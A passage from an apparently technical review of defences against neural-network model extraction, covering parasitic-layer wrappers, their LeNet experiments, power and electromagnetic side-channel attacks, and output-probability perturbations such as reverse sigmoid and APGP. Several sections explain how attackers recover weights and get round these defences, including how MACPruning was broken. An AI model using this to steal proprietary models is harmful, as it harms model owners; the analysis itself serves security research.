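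The argument up to here is a proof. Chabanne and colleagues then claim, without proof, that a trained filter will not have this form "with high probability". When β = 0, the condition is that all 24 weights are zero, which gives the plain copying filter. A network trained to copy might well approach that filter, so the argument depends on the noise to keep it away. A filter whose 24 weights are about 0.001 passes the test, but its boundary may lie so close to B's that the attacker recovers almost the same weights.

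Two neurons in the same wrapper layer apply the same filter to different patches. If they shared a boundary, their inputs would be zero at the same points. But some first-layer neuron feeds only one of them, and the linear-independence assumption lets us raise that neuron's value alone. If its filter weight is not zero, this changes only one wrapper neuron's input, which proves that the boundaries differ. The proof assumes no padding, although the recipe requires padding. Near an edge, one padded patch can lie entirely inside its neighbour, but the neighbour then has an input that the smaller patch lacks, so the same argument works with the two neurons swapped.

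There is no proof for deeper layers. The values entering a deeper convolution have already gone through other ReLUs, so nobody can set them freely. Chabanne and colleagues write down the equations that two coinciding boundaries would have to satisfy everywhere, and consider it very unlikely that these equations hold. This seems plausible for weights without any special pattern, but weights trained to copy their input have one.

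The independence assumption also excludes many networks because it requires at least as many inputs as first-layer neurons. Chabanne and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for some of the most interesting networks. For example, a convolutional layer that turns a 28 × 28 image into six grids of the same size has 4,704 neurons but only 784 inputs. However, the argument only requires controlling the neurons that feed the wrapper, so it could still apply if 256 of them do.

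Even where the proof holds, it does not show that a decoy boundary crosses the region where the data lie. For example, a bias-free neuron with only positive weights never switches from positive to negative when its inputs come from ReLUs. It counts towards the 1,792 units but creates no decoy boundary for the attacker to filter out.

### Where to put the wrapper, and how many to use

A wrapper placed between layers affects only the neurons after it. Their boundaries bend where they meet the decoys, but the boundaries of earlier neurons stay where they were because those neurons receive the same inputs. If the wrapper comes after the first layer, an attacker can still compute that layer's weights from changes in the slope of the model's output. Placing the wrapper earlier leaves fewer of the base model's boundaries unchanged, and only a wrapper at the input can affect all of them.

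It also matters whether the wrapper comes before or after the chosen layer's activation function. Chabanne and colleagues tried both on versions of LeNet, an early convolutional network for recognising handwritten digits. A wrapper that ends in a ReLU cannot return negative numbers, so it cannot faithfully copy the values that enter an activation function, some of which are negative. Placing the wrapper after a ReLU avoids this problem, but a real layer's outputs can still be larger than 1 or mostly zero, unlike the random grids in the recipe. The scaling rule helps with large values when there are no biases or batch normalisation, because the error then grows in proportion to the input, but it does not help with unfamiliar patterns of zeros.

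The owner can wrap all of a layer's outputs or only some. In the experiments, the 256 wrapped outputs were the first or last in the layer, but Chabanne and colleagues suggest that an owner could pick them at random. Wrapping only some outputs requires less computation and lets the owner use different wrappers on different parts of the layer. Wrapping all of them affects everything downstream, and Chabanne and colleagues think a smaller noise on every output works better than a larger noise on a few. The wrapper has 300 weights either way, because the same filters slide over a larger square when there are more outputs. The square arrangement puts neurons side by side that may be unrelated. This wouldn't matter if the wrapper copied its inputs exactly, but the distortion mixes each neuron's value with those of its neighbours in the square.

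Several wrappers can go into one base model, in the same layer or in different ones. Chabanne and colleagues tried up to three at once, with little loss of accuracy in the combinations they report. Each wrapper adds computation and passes its distortion on to whatever follows it.

Chabanne and colleagues train wrappers separately from the base model, which makes them easy to combine. An owner can train a collection of wrappers once, on random numbers, then choose those that suit a particular model, or replace them between queries. Rakin and colleagues have to train the whole network together with its noise. Chabanne and colleagues think retraining a base model for every wrapper would take too much computation.

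Idemia, where Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga worked, filed a related patent application in the United States. Its claims, which IP Author's *Prosecution Insights* reproduces, cover choosing one or more wrappers from a ready-made set, and also learning the parameters of the base model and wrapper from training data. One claim describes wrappers with two or three convolutional layers instead of four. In January 2026, the examiner rejected all the claims, mostly on the grounds that an earlier patent already described the method. An owner who trained the base model and wrapper together would need another way to keep the wrapper near the identity, because training only for correct answers would let the wrapper learn part of the base model's task.

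## Measuring what the wrapper costs and what it changes

Chabanne and colleagues measured how much accuracy their wrapped models lost and how many adversarial examples made for the base model stopped working. They used the second number as a stand-in for resistance to extraction, which they did not measure.

### The experiment

The base model is LeNet, trained on MNIST. It labels 98.78% of the images correctly, and a second version with batch normalisation after each convolution labels 99.11% correctly. Most of the wrappers cover 256 outputs of the second convolutional layer, and their training noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The 2021 conference version adds tests in which one wrapper covers the whole first layer and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

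To make adversarial examples, Chabanne and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2015. It relies on the loss L, a number that rises as the model becomes less confident of the correct label y. The slope of L with respect to a pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss. The method changes every pixel by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises it:

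x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. They start with ε = 0.05 and add another 0.05 until the base model gives a wrong label. They do this for the first 200 MNIST images, show the altered images to the wrapped model, and count how many no longer fool it. Below, these examples are called undone. The count leaves out examples that fool both models into different wrong labels.

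The reasoning behind the measure is that the shortest route from an image to another class depends on how the critical hyperplanes divide the input space. Chabanne and colleagues argue that two models that divide it in the same way have the same adversarial examples, so a change in the examples indicates a change in the hyperplanes. Guiga's thesis, *Software protections for artificial neural networks*, uses the same measure.

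### What the results look like

The table gives ten of the published results. The base model's accuracy is 98.78% in the first row and 99.11% in the others. "BN" means the wrapper contains batch normalisation, and "limited" means training kept the overall size of the wrapper's biases below 0.05.

| Where the wrapper is | Biases | Noise | Accuracy | Examples undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 outputs, second layer | limited | 0.2 | 98.69% | 24.5% |
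| 256 outputs, second layer, before activation | limited | 0.2 | 96.64% | 37.5% |
| Whole first layer | none | 0.1 | 99.18% | 16.5% |
| Whole first layer | none | 0.2 | 98.28% | 42% |
| Whole first layer | none | 0.3 | 93.33% | 52% |
| Whole first layer, BN | limited | 0.1 | 93.58% | 48% |
| Whole first layer, BN | limited | 0.2 | 99.05% | 32% |
| Whole first layer, BN | limited | 0.3 | 97.55% | 46.5% |
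| Whole first layer, BN | none | 0.1 | 99.11% | 9% |
| Three wrappers of 256 outputs, second layer, BN | two limited, one none | 0.2 | 98.89% | 43% |

Wrappers often reduce accuracy only slightly. With a single wrapper on 256 outputs after the activation function, accuracy fell by at most 0.28 points and sometimes rose slightly. It fell much more in the second row, where the wrapper was placed before the activation function. One possible cause is that a wrapper ending in a ReLU cannot pass on negative numbers. But a similar wrapper in the same place, with batch normalisation, reduced accuracy by only 0.06 points, so this can't be the whole explanation.

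Wrapping the whole first layer generally undid more examples, and Chabanne and colleagues consider this the more interesting strategy. Wrapping only 256 of that layer's outputs had almost no effect on either figure. The first layer of the usual LeNet has 4,704 outputs, arranged in six 28 × 28 grids, so the smaller wrapper would cover about 5% of them. If the outputs are in image order, the first 256 come from the top nine rows of one grid, where MNIST images are mostly background.

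More noise does not always lower accuracy or increase the number of undone examples. For the whole-layer wrappers without batch normalisation or biases, accuracy falls from 99.18% to 93.33% as the noise rises. With batch normalisation and limited biases, accuracy rises from 93.58% at the smallest noise to 99.05%, then falls to 97.55%. The smallest noise also gives the most undone examples in this setup.

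Chance in training is a likely reason. Each row seems to describe a single trained wrapper, and two of the rows nearly repeat the same experiment by accident. At noise 0.1, the whole-layer wrappers with batch normalisation differ only in whether their biases are limited or absent. If the limit applies only to the biases that batch normalisation cancels, both wrappers can compute the same functions. Yet one leaves accuracy at 99.11% and undoes 9% of the examples, while the other lowers accuracy to 93.58% and undoes 48%. So an owner cannot choose a noise level from the table and expect to get the accuracy listed for it.

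The same problem makes the effect of removing the biases hard to judge. Chabanne and colleagues observe that wrappers without biases undo fewer examples and reduce accuracy less. The wrapper without biases did undo fewer examples in nine of the twelve pairs of single wrappers that differ only in the bias setting. In the other three, it undid more, and in one of these, at noise 0.3 without batch normalisation, it also had much lower accuracy (93.33%, against 98.27% with limited biases).

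There is also sampling error, because the figures for undone examples come from only 200 images. For a true share p and n images, a 95% margin is roughly

1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

With n = 200, this margin of error is about 6 points either way when p is between 25% and 30%. A reported 27.5% is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 21% to 34%. Two wrappers tested on the same 200 examples can be compared more precisely than this, but that requires knowing which examples each wrapper undid, and the tables contain only totals.

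### Accuracy hides changed answers

A wrapper can change many answers without changing accuracy if it corrects as many mistakes as it introduces. Accuracy also stays the same when the wrapper replaces one wrong label with another.

If the published figures come from MNIST's standard test set of 10,000 images, the base model in the first row of the table makes 122 mistakes and the wrapped model makes 131. The wrapper may have changed as few as nine answers, or as many as 253 if the two models make their mistakes on entirely different images. Agreement between the models could therefore be anywhere from 97.47% to 99.91%, and the accuracy figures are not enough to narrow that range.

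Even a wrapper that improves accuracy changes some of the model's answers. One wrapper on the second layer raised accuracy from 99.11% to 99.24%, so it must have changed at least 13 answers. This matters to an owner who has promised customers that the model behaves as before, or who has tuned other software to its mistakes. Most of the published accuracies differ from the base model's, so *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, goes too far in describing parasitic layers as redundant layers that do not change the functionality.

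The adversarial examples partly show how often the two models agree on a very different set of inputs. The models disagree whenever an example is undone, because the base model gives the wrong label and the wrapped model gives the right one. If 24.5% of the 200 examples are undone, the models agree on at most 75.5% of them, and on fewer if they give different wrong labels to some examples. The wrapped model can therefore match the base model very closely on ordinary digits but much less closely on images near a class boundary.

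Chabanne and colleagues had both models, so they could have counted the matching labels directly. An owner should report this count next to the accuracy and say which inputs it comes from.

### What an undone adversarial example shows

The experiments show that the wrappers moved the boundaries between classes, but an attacker who recovers weights mostly works with critical hyperplanes. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines the two separately. At a decision-boundary point, the two largest logits are equal, so a small change to the input can change the label. Most critical points are far from any change of label. In a network with max pooling, critical points include inputs where two values tie for the largest in a patch.

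The toy network from the previous sections shows how far the two can come apart:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 + x2).

Suppose a service returns "yes" when the output is above zero and "no" otherwise. At (0.6, 0.1), the output is −0.4 and the answer is "no". The slope there is (5, −4), so the fast gradient sign method raises x1 and lowers x2. With ε = 0.05, it produces the adversarial example (0.65, 0.05), where the output is 0.05 and the answer is "yes".

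Suppose the owner now adds a simple wrapper that subtracts 0.1 from every output. The output at (0.65, 0.05) becomes −0.05, so the answer there is "no" again and the example no longer works. The answer at (0.6, 0.1) is still "no". But the wrapper contains no ReLU, so it adds no decoy boundary and leaves both of the network's critical hyperplanes where they were. An attacker with access to the outputs recovers P and Q just as before, and only the constant in the output layer is different.

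The two-input wrapper from the previous section, which adds 0.1·ReLU(x1 − x2) to x1, does create a decoy boundary. With this wrapper in front, the output is −0.15 at (0.6, 0.1) and 0.35 at (0.65, 0.05), so the answers are still "no" and "yes" and the adversarial example works as well as before. On this one example, the measure gives the maximum score to a wrapper that does nothing against weight recovery and zero to one that adds a decoy.

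The argument behind the measure fails in both directions. Two networks can have identical critical hyperplanes but different adversarial examples, because the class boundary also depends on the output layer and the size of the slopes. A network can also gain a critical hyperplane while a given adversarial example keeps working. A high share of undone examples is some evidence that a wrapper did more than copy its input perfectly, but we can infer little from it about how many decoys there are or whether they would hinder an attacker.

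Class boundaries matter more when the service returns only labels, because the attacker can then observe only changes of label. Attacks in this setting look for dual points, which are critical points that also lie on a class boundary. However, Liu and colleagues report that dual points and ordinary critical points yield the same recovered vectors, which the attacker uses to compute the weights. Moving the class boundary changes where she finds dual points but does not by itself change the weights she computes from them.

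The examples are also easy to undo. Chabanne and colleagues stop at the first value of ε that works, so the base model still gave the right label one step earlier. The example therefore lies at most one step of 0.05 beyond the class boundary, along the path from the original image. In the toy network, the output barely exceeded zero, and a change of 0.1 reversed it. Almost any disturbance inside the model will push some of these borderline images back to the correct side.

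This makes it important to know how many examples would be undone by a change unrelated to decoy boundaries, such as adding a constant to the wrapped values, adding random noise as large as the wrapper's own error, or using a second LeNet trained from a different starting point. Chabanne and colleagues report no such control. If ordinary noise also undid a quarter of the examples, the 24.5% in the first row would be no evidence for the decoys.

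The wrapper undoes some adversarial examples, but Chabanne and colleagues point out that it leaves others unchanged. An attacker who can compute the wrapped model's gradients can also make new examples for it, so the wrapper is not a defence against adversarial attacks.

A direct test would be to try to extract a wrapped model. Chabanne and colleagues leave this to future work in the conference version, where they say they would like to implement the attack by Carlini and colleagues. They also want to extend their proofs to measure how much information a wrapped model discloses. The 2022 survey nevertheless describes the added layers as making the model "more difficult to steal", which is their purpose but has not yet been shown.

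Related work shows why such a test is worth running. The simulations in *Parasite* measure the quality of the stolen model, although they don't fill the gap because they concern changing wrappers and electromagnetic measurements. The base model, an image classifier called MobileNetV2, had an accuracy of 71.41%. With a one-layer wrapper and noise of 0.1, the extracted model reached only 12.9%. With noise of 0.01, it matched the base model's accuracy despite the wrapper. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports tests of two other defences, one that perturbs inputs and one that perturbs outputs, against attackers who train copies. The researchers chose defences that change only a small fraction of predictions. In most cases, the copy's performance fell by no more than 1%.

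### The added computation

Chabanne and colleagues describe the overhead of adding ready-made wrappers as small, since it consists only of extra computation when the model runs. They report no running times, but the number of multiplications can be calculated from the design.

A wrapper on 256 outputs has 300 weights and uses each at up to 256 positions, so it needs at most 300 × 256 = 76,800 multiplications per image. Batch normalisation need not add to this, because after training the owner can merge its fixed values into the convolution before it.

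Whether 76,800 is a lot depends on the base model. A common version of LeNet has two convolutional layers, with six and sixteen 5 × 5 filters, followed by fully connected layers of 120, 84 and 10 neurons. It needs about 417,000 multiplications:

| Part of LeNet | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 117,600 |
| Second convolution | 240,000 |
| Fully connected layers | 58,920 |

One wrapper on 256 outputs would add about 18% to this, and three would add about 55%.

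Wrapping a whole layer, the strategy that undid the most examples, also requires by far the most computation for a network this small, because the wrapper has to apply its filters to every output. For a first layer with 4,704 outputs, the wrapper needs about 1.4 million multiplications, more than three times as many as the rest of the network. Chabanne and colleagues say that whole-layer wrapping requires a square number of outputs, and 4,704 is not a square, so the LeNet they tested must have differed somewhat from this version or had its outputs padded.

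A wrapper adds delay as well as multiplications. Its four convolutions have to run one after another, and if the next layer of the base model needs the wrapped values, it can't start until they finish. On hardware that performs many multiplications at once, this delay can matter more than the number of multiplications.

In larger models, a small wrapper adds almost nothing to the total computation. For example, a wrapper on 256 outputs adds less than 0.03% to a network that needs 300 million multiplications. But it also covers a much smaller share of the values passing through the network, and the LeNet results don't show how much effect such a wrapper would have.

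## Changing the wrapper at every query

The wrappers in the LeNet experiments were fixed, so each wrapped model always gave the same answer to the same image. Chabanne and colleagues briefly suggested that a server could instead insert different wrappers at random places in the base model for each query, but they did not test this idea in that paper. Later work developed it as a defence against attackers who measure the device that runs the model.

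### How physical measurements reveal weights

A processor's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the numbers it handles. A trace is a recording of one of these signals while the model runs. For small processors, *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) adopts the common assumption that the signal depends on how many 1s are in the binary form of the number just computed.

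Suppose the input is 3 and the attacker wants to know the weight that multiplies it. If the weight is 5, the product is 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four 1s. If the weight is 6, the product is 18, which is 10010 in binary and has two. A single trace is usually too noisy to tell these apart, so the attacker collects traces for many known inputs and keeps the candidate weight whose predictions correlate best with the traces.

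Some weights give identical predictions. For example, weights of 5 and 10 turn 3 into 15 and 30, which are 1111 and 11110 in binary. Both have four 1s because doubling a binary number adds a zero at the end. Ding and colleagues report that this ambiguity affects 191 of the 256 possible 8-bit weights. The attacker avoids it by predicting running sums instead of single products, so she has to recover the weights in order.

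Larger chips are vulnerable too. Earlier attacks on graphics processors had recovered only the model's architecture, but those in *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered weights and biases from two Nvidia Jetson devices. In the survey *SoK*, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) find that physical attacks depend heavily on the platform and make different assumptions about the attacker. The number of traces needed to attack one device is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for another.

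### Hiding what enters the first layer

The attacker bases all these predictions on a known input. If a wrapper at the input changes the 3 to a 4, the processor computes 4 × 5 = 20, or 10100 in binary, which has two 1s instead of the four the attacker expected.

A fixed wrapper gives little protection because it becomes the first layer of the wrapped model. The attacker knows its input, so she can recover its weights in the usual way and then calculate its output. If the device uses a new wrapper on every run, she gets only one trace of each wrapper.

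Chabanne, Danger, Guiga and Kühne simulated this defence in *Parasite*. In their first simulation, the attacker used 128 traces to extract four convolutional layers of MobileNetV2 from behind a one-layer wrapper. Noise of 0.1 reduced the extracted model's accuracy to 12.9%, while noise of 0.01 did not reduce it. Even with the smaller noise, the extracted weights matched the originals less well in deeper layers, as expected, because the attacker needs the earlier layers to work out what enters the later ones. But these errors were too small to matter to someone who only wants a working copy.

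The simulation is a demanding test of the defence in that it assumes perfect conditions for the attacker. The researchers call this unrealistic and say that real attacks are much harder. The test is less demanding in its number of traces. Casalino and colleagues used 50,000 per experiment on a real device, and extra traces help against changing wrappers as well as against measurement noise. If the wrappers' errors average out to zero whatever the input, the predictions for the true weight will still correlate with the measurements, only more weakly. Ding and colleagues use the standard rule that the number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the signal's strength. By that rule, if a set of wrappers halved the correlation, the attacker would need about four times as many traces. The 12.9% might therefore rise considerably with more data.

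The owner must also be able to tolerate noise of 0.1. Wrappers trained with this much noise affected LeNet's accuracy very unevenly, and a different model with the wrapper at its input could do better or worse.

The established alternative is masking, which splits each sensitive value into random parts so that no single part reveals it. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* proves that its masked operations are secure against power attacks, but they make the network about two to five times slower. The evidence for changing wrappers comes from simulations.

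Guiga's thesis, *Software protections for artificial neural networks*, also uses changing components to defend against adversarial examples. These components are autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Because the autoencoders change, an attacker cannot be sure that an example tuned to one version of the model will fool the next. The thesis reports that this defence works against common adversarial attacks.

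### How another random defence failed

MACPruning, the defence that Casalino and colleagues broke, also relies on random changes between runs. Because the device skips some pixels, the attacker doesn't know which products are in the running sum, and the remaining operations happen earlier than she expects. If the device uses each pixel with probability p, Ding and colleagues calculate that recovering the j-th weight takes R times as many traces as before, where

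R = p⁻² · max(p, 1 − p)^(−2(j − 1)).

With p = 0.5, this is 4ʲ, so the fifth weight requires 1,024 times as many traces. To preserve accuracy, the device can always use the most important pixels. In one CIFAR10 test, MobileNetV2 always used 40% of the pixels and averaged 70%. It lost 1.72% of its accuracy and took 0.61% longer to run.

Casalino and colleagues built their own version of the defence because Ding and colleagues had not released theirs. They attacked 35 weights in a small network on a microcontroller. The standard attack recovered 34 of them without the defence, but only 3 of the 25 important ones with it.

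They then adapted the attack. The processor follows one path through the code for an important pixel, another for an unimportant pixel that it uses, and another for a pixel that it skips. Each path leaves a different pattern in the trace. By matching these patterns, Casalino and colleagues found out which pixels the device had skipped in each run. They removed those pixels from the known inputs, cut out the parts of the traces that belonged to important pixels, and lined them up. The standard attack then recovered 24 of the 25 important weights from fewer than 50,000 traces. (For each weight, they assumed that the attacker had already found the earlier ones.)

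According to Casalino and colleagues, hiding the different paths would not be enough to repair MACPruning. As long as skipping a pixel looks different from using it, an attacker can compare many traces and find the pixels that the device never skips, which are mostly the important ones.

This attack would not transfer directly to changing wrappers. If all the wrappers have the same layers, the processor can perform the same steps whichever one it uses, leaving no obvious pattern to match. Even after identifying the wrapper, the attacker would need its weights to undo it, because a wrapper alters the values themselves, whereas MACPruning keeps the true values of the pixels that the device uses.

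Here too, the randomness protects the model only while the attacker can't discover the random choice. Inserting wrappers at random places, as Chabanne and colleagues suggest for a server, would change the order of operations on a physical device and might help an attacker sort the traces. A small stock of wrappers is a more serious weakness. If the device chooses among ten, 50,000 traces will include about 5,000 for each. An attacker who can sort them has ten sets of traces from models with fixed wrappers, and can start by recovering a wrapper's weights. A convincing test of changing wrappers would have to include an attacker who tries this.

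### Measuring slopes when the answers vary

An attacker who only sends queries recovers weights by comparing the answers to nearby inputs. Changing the wrapper between queries can alter an answer by far more than the difference she wants to measure. Nobody seems to have published a query attack on a model whose wrapper changes, so the figures below are calculated using an assumed amount of noise.

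Suppose the changing wrappers add an independent random error with standard deviation σ to each answer. The attacker can estimate the change of slope at a critical point x from three queries a distance h apart:

change of slope ≈ (f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)) / h.

Each answer comes from a different wrapper, so the three errors do not cancel. Their variances add up to σ² + 4σ² + σ² = 6σ², so the estimate has a standard error of √6·σ/h.

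At the point (1, 1) in the toy network, the slope along x1 changes by 6. With σ = 0.01 and h = 0.001, the standard error is about 24.5, which makes the estimate useless. With h = 0.1, the standard error is 0.245. If the attacker also sends each query 100 times and averages the answers, the error falls to 0.0245, so she can measure the change to within about half a percent with 300 queries.

The owner could stop this kind of averaging by letting the input determine the wrapper, so that a repeated query always gets the same answer. But the attacker can instead query many slightly different inputs and fit a straight line to the answers. With 100 inputs on each side of the corner, spread evenly over a distance of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.05.

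Wide spacing works well in the toy network because its corners are far apart. In a large network, other boundaries may lie between the three points, and the formula then mixes their changes of slope. Suppose there is a boundary every 0.01 along the attacker's line. The interval from x − 0.1 to x + 0.1 then contains about 20 of them. To isolate one, she has to reduce h to 0.005, which raises the standard error to 4.9, and she needs 40,000 repeats at each point to bring it back down to 0.0245. For a network with 784 inputs, she needs two points per input and one shared point in the middle, or 1,569 in all, so a single neuron takes about 63 million queries. Carlini and colleagues needed only about three million for an entire network with that many inputs.

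The precision is also much lower. In the toy network, standard errors of 0.0245 leave P's weight ratio of −0.5 uncertain by about 0.005. Reducing the error to 10⁻⁶ by averaging would take about two billion repeats at each point, even with h = 0.1, and that error can still be too large for recovering a third layer. If the noise is this large and independent, an attacker might get rough weights for the first layer but would struggle to recover deeper layers.

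### What averaging recovers

Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from wrapper to wrapper. With enough repeats, the attacker learns the average of all the wrapped models, which is generally not the base model.

The average output has rounded corners. Take the one-neuron model ReLU(x − 1), and suppose each wrapper adds to x a number drawn uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1. The average output is 0 below x = 0.9, x − 1 above x = 1.1, and (x − 0.9)²/0.4 in between. At x = 1, the three-point formula with h = 0.1 gives a change of slope of 0.5 instead of the true value of 1. The attacker can get the right value by measuring the slopes below 0.9 and above 1.1, and she can locate the corner by extending the two straight pieces until they meet, at exactly x = 1. This works only if there is enough room on both sides before the next boundary.

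An error that all the wrappers share is harder to remove. The two-input wrapper from the earlier example adds 0.1·ReLU(x1 − x2) to x1. Suppose the server replaces the factor 0.1 with a random number between 0 and 0.2 for each query. Below the diagonal, P's weight ratio still averages about −0.55, and more repeats will not bring it to −0.5. The attacker has to handle this part of the distortion as she would a fixed wrapper.

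It is unclear how large the shared error would be for parasitic layers. Their training noise averages to zero over many wrappers, which helps the attacker. But the layers share an architecture and training method, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

### How many wrappers the owner needs

With only ten wrappers, the attacker may not need to average. A repeated query can get at most ten different answers, and she will see them all after about 29 attempts on average. She can then move the input by a millionth and collect the answers again. In the toy network, this changes each answer by a few millionths, while answers from different wrappers typically differ by thousandths. She can therefore match each new answer to the old one from the same wrapper, unless the service rounds its outputs too coarsely.

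By following a single wrapper from point to point, she can measure the slopes of one fixed wrapped model without random error. This takes about ten times as many queries, because she has to wait for the right wrapper to come up, but that is a much smaller obstacle than the millions of extra queries in the calculation above.

The owner can make this harder by combining wrappers. Ten wrappers in each of three places give 1,000 versions of the model, and choosing at random which outputs to wrap gives many more. The owner can also train more wrappers. At 300 weights each and one byte per weight, 1,000 wrappers take up about 300 kilobytes, which is negligible for a server but a lot for a small microcontroller.

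The variation also affects users. A customer who submits an image near a class boundary twice may get two different labels, which can be worse for some applications than slightly lower accuracy. An owner worried only about queries can produce a similar random error more easily by adding noise to the output probabilities. The stronger reason to change wrappers inside or in front of the model is to hide intermediate values from someone who can measure the device.

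## Wrapping the output probabilities

An owner who worries only about extraction through queries can leave the base model unchanged and alter the probabilities just before the service returns them, to hinder the training of a copy. These wrappers usually keep the top label (the most likely class) but change the probabilities, so they are close to the identity in their labels but often far from it in their probabilities.

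The probabilities are worth hiding because they let an attacker copy the model with fewer queries. If a model labels a photograph "cat", its probabilities might also show that it is only 70% confident and assigns most of the remaining probability to "lynx". In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found that a copy trained on probabilities from a CIFAR-10 model reached 78% agreement with it after 4,800 queries, while a copy trained on labels needed 19,200.

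Random noise does not reliably hide the probabilities. Lee and colleagues added noise that left the order of the classes unchanged and allowed the attacker 19,200 queries. The copy's agreement with the original model fell from 82% to 46% on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 95% on Fashion-MNIST. They proposed changing the probabilities with a fixed formula instead, which also prevents an attacker from removing the change by repeating a query and averaging the results.

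### Reverse sigmoid, a fixed formula

If y_j is the base model's probability for class j, the service returns

ŷ_j = α·[y_j − β·(s(γ·s⁻¹(y_j)) − 1/2)].

Here s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function and s⁻¹(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)) is its inverse. The owner chooses β, which sets the size of the change, and γ, which sets its shape. The factor α, which differs for each answer, makes the returned probabilities add up to 1. The expression in square brackets lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below it.

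With γ = 0.5, the sigmoid term simplifies to √y/(√y + √(1 − y)). Take β = 0.64 and a true answer of 0.88 for cat, 0.10 for lynx and 0.02 for dog. The brackets give

- cat: 0.88 − 0.64·(0.730 − 0.5) ≈ 0.733
- lynx: 0.10 − 0.64·(0.25 − 0.5) = 0.26
- dog: 0.02 − 0.64·(0.125 − 0.5) = 0.26

These add up to about 1.253, so the service divides each by that sum and returns roughly 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Cat still has the highest probability, but lynx and dog now look equally likely.

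Dog and lynx come out equal because the formula can give two different small probabilities the same value. As y rises from 0, the bracket starts at β/2 = 0.32, falls to about 0.25 near y = 0.05, and then climbs again. It reaches the same value at dog's 0.02, on the way down, and at lynx's 0.10, on the way up. If the true probabilities of lynx and dog were swapped, the service would return exactly the same answer. True probabilities of about (0.84, 0.08, 0.08) and (0.97, 0.015, 0.015) would also produce that answer, to two decimals. According to Lee and colleagues, each answer can have up to 2ᴷ candidate sets of true probabilities, where K is the number of classes.

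The changes can be very large. On MNIST, the returned probabilities differed from the true ones by an average of 0.17 per class, or a total of 1.7 over the ten classes, where the largest possible total is 2. If the base model gives a digit a probability of 100%, a total change of 1.7 lowers it to about 15% and spreads the other 85% among the other nine digits.

The formula can change the top label. When β·γ is greater than 1, the bracketed expression decreases as y increases near 0.5, so close probabilities such as 0.55 and 0.45 can swap order. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%, but the wrapped model agreed with the base model on 85% of the images.

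When an attacker made 19,200 queries and trained on the altered probabilities as if they were genuine, the copy's agreement fell from 93% to 68% on MNIST, from 82% to 40% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 2% on CIFAR-100. An attacker who trained only on the top labels got back to 78% on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues expected this. They aimed to leave the attacker with nothing better than labels, so that she would have to pay for more queries.

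They also tested attackers who know about the defence. One added the same formula to the end of her copy and reached 10% agreement, which is chance level for ten classes. Another trained a small network on 16,670 pairs of true and altered answers to reverse the formula, and reached 22%. An attacker who ignores the defence reaches 40%, so the 22% looks more like the result of a poor attempt at reversal than evidence that reversal is impossible.

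### Training the wrapper

Cheng and Cheng's accuracy-preserving generative perturbation (APGP), published in 2023, replaces the formula with a small trained network. 张 (2024), in *基于输入输出扰动的模型窃取防御方法*, a seminar presentation at the Beijing Institute of Technology, sets out how it works. The network G takes the base model's scores p_n for the n-th training input and produces new ones. Its training maximises

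(1/N)·Σ_n d(σ(G(p_n)), σ(p_n))

on condition that G(p_n) ranks the classes in the same order as p_n. Here σ is softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and d is a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The wrapper therefore learns to push every answer as far from the truth as the ranking allows.

Training by gradients can't handle the ranking condition directly, because a ranking changes in jumps. One option is to subtract a penalty whenever two neighbouring classes come out in the wrong order, but 张 notes that this can have trouble converging. APGP instead forces the right order. If we number the classes from least to most likely, the idea is

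q_1 = G_1, and q_i = max(G_i, q_(i−1) + e^δ) for the others,

where δ is a trained number and e^δ is always positive. Suppose G produces 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and e^δ is 0.1. The corrected scores are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which softmax turns into about 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. (The presentation prints G_(i−1) in place of q_(i−1). With these numbers, that would give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and the most likely class would come last.)

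A variant preserves the order of only the top K classes. With K = 1, the wrapper can reorder all the classes below the top one, which gives it more ways to mislead the attacker. 张 reports that APGP kept the copy's accuracy low and the service's accuracy high on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (everyday objects) and CUB-200 (birds), against two attacks. Preserving only the top label worked better than preserving the whole order.

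张 also questions how APGP measures its harm to users. Top-label accuracy counts (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) and (0.5, 0.26, 0.24) as the same answer, but they differ for a customer who relies on the confidence. The distance between the two sets of probabilities would measure that difference. The presentation also covers attackers who use every number the service returns, but not those who use only labels.

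APGP is fast because each answer needs only one pass through a small network. Prediction poisoning instead solves a new optimisation problem for every answer to find the probabilities that would most misdirect the copy's training. The boundary differential privacy layer of 2019 randomises answers near the boundary between classes, so it is not designed to keep every label.

*Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses an even simpler learned wrapper, which multiplies the output probabilities by a single trained matrix, T. To train T, the owner trains a stand-in for the attacker's copy on the altered probabilities and adjusts T to make the stand-in less likely to give the base model's label. A second term in the objective keeps that label the most probable one in the output users receive. Wu and colleagues prove that training on the altered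 probabilities amounts to a weighted form of training on partly mislabelled data.

The comparison with mislabelled data also suggests a way round the defence. Researchers who work with noisy labels already correct for the noise by multiplying the model's output by such a matrix during training. An attacker who knows T, or can estimate it, could do the same with her copy.

### Undoing the wrapper

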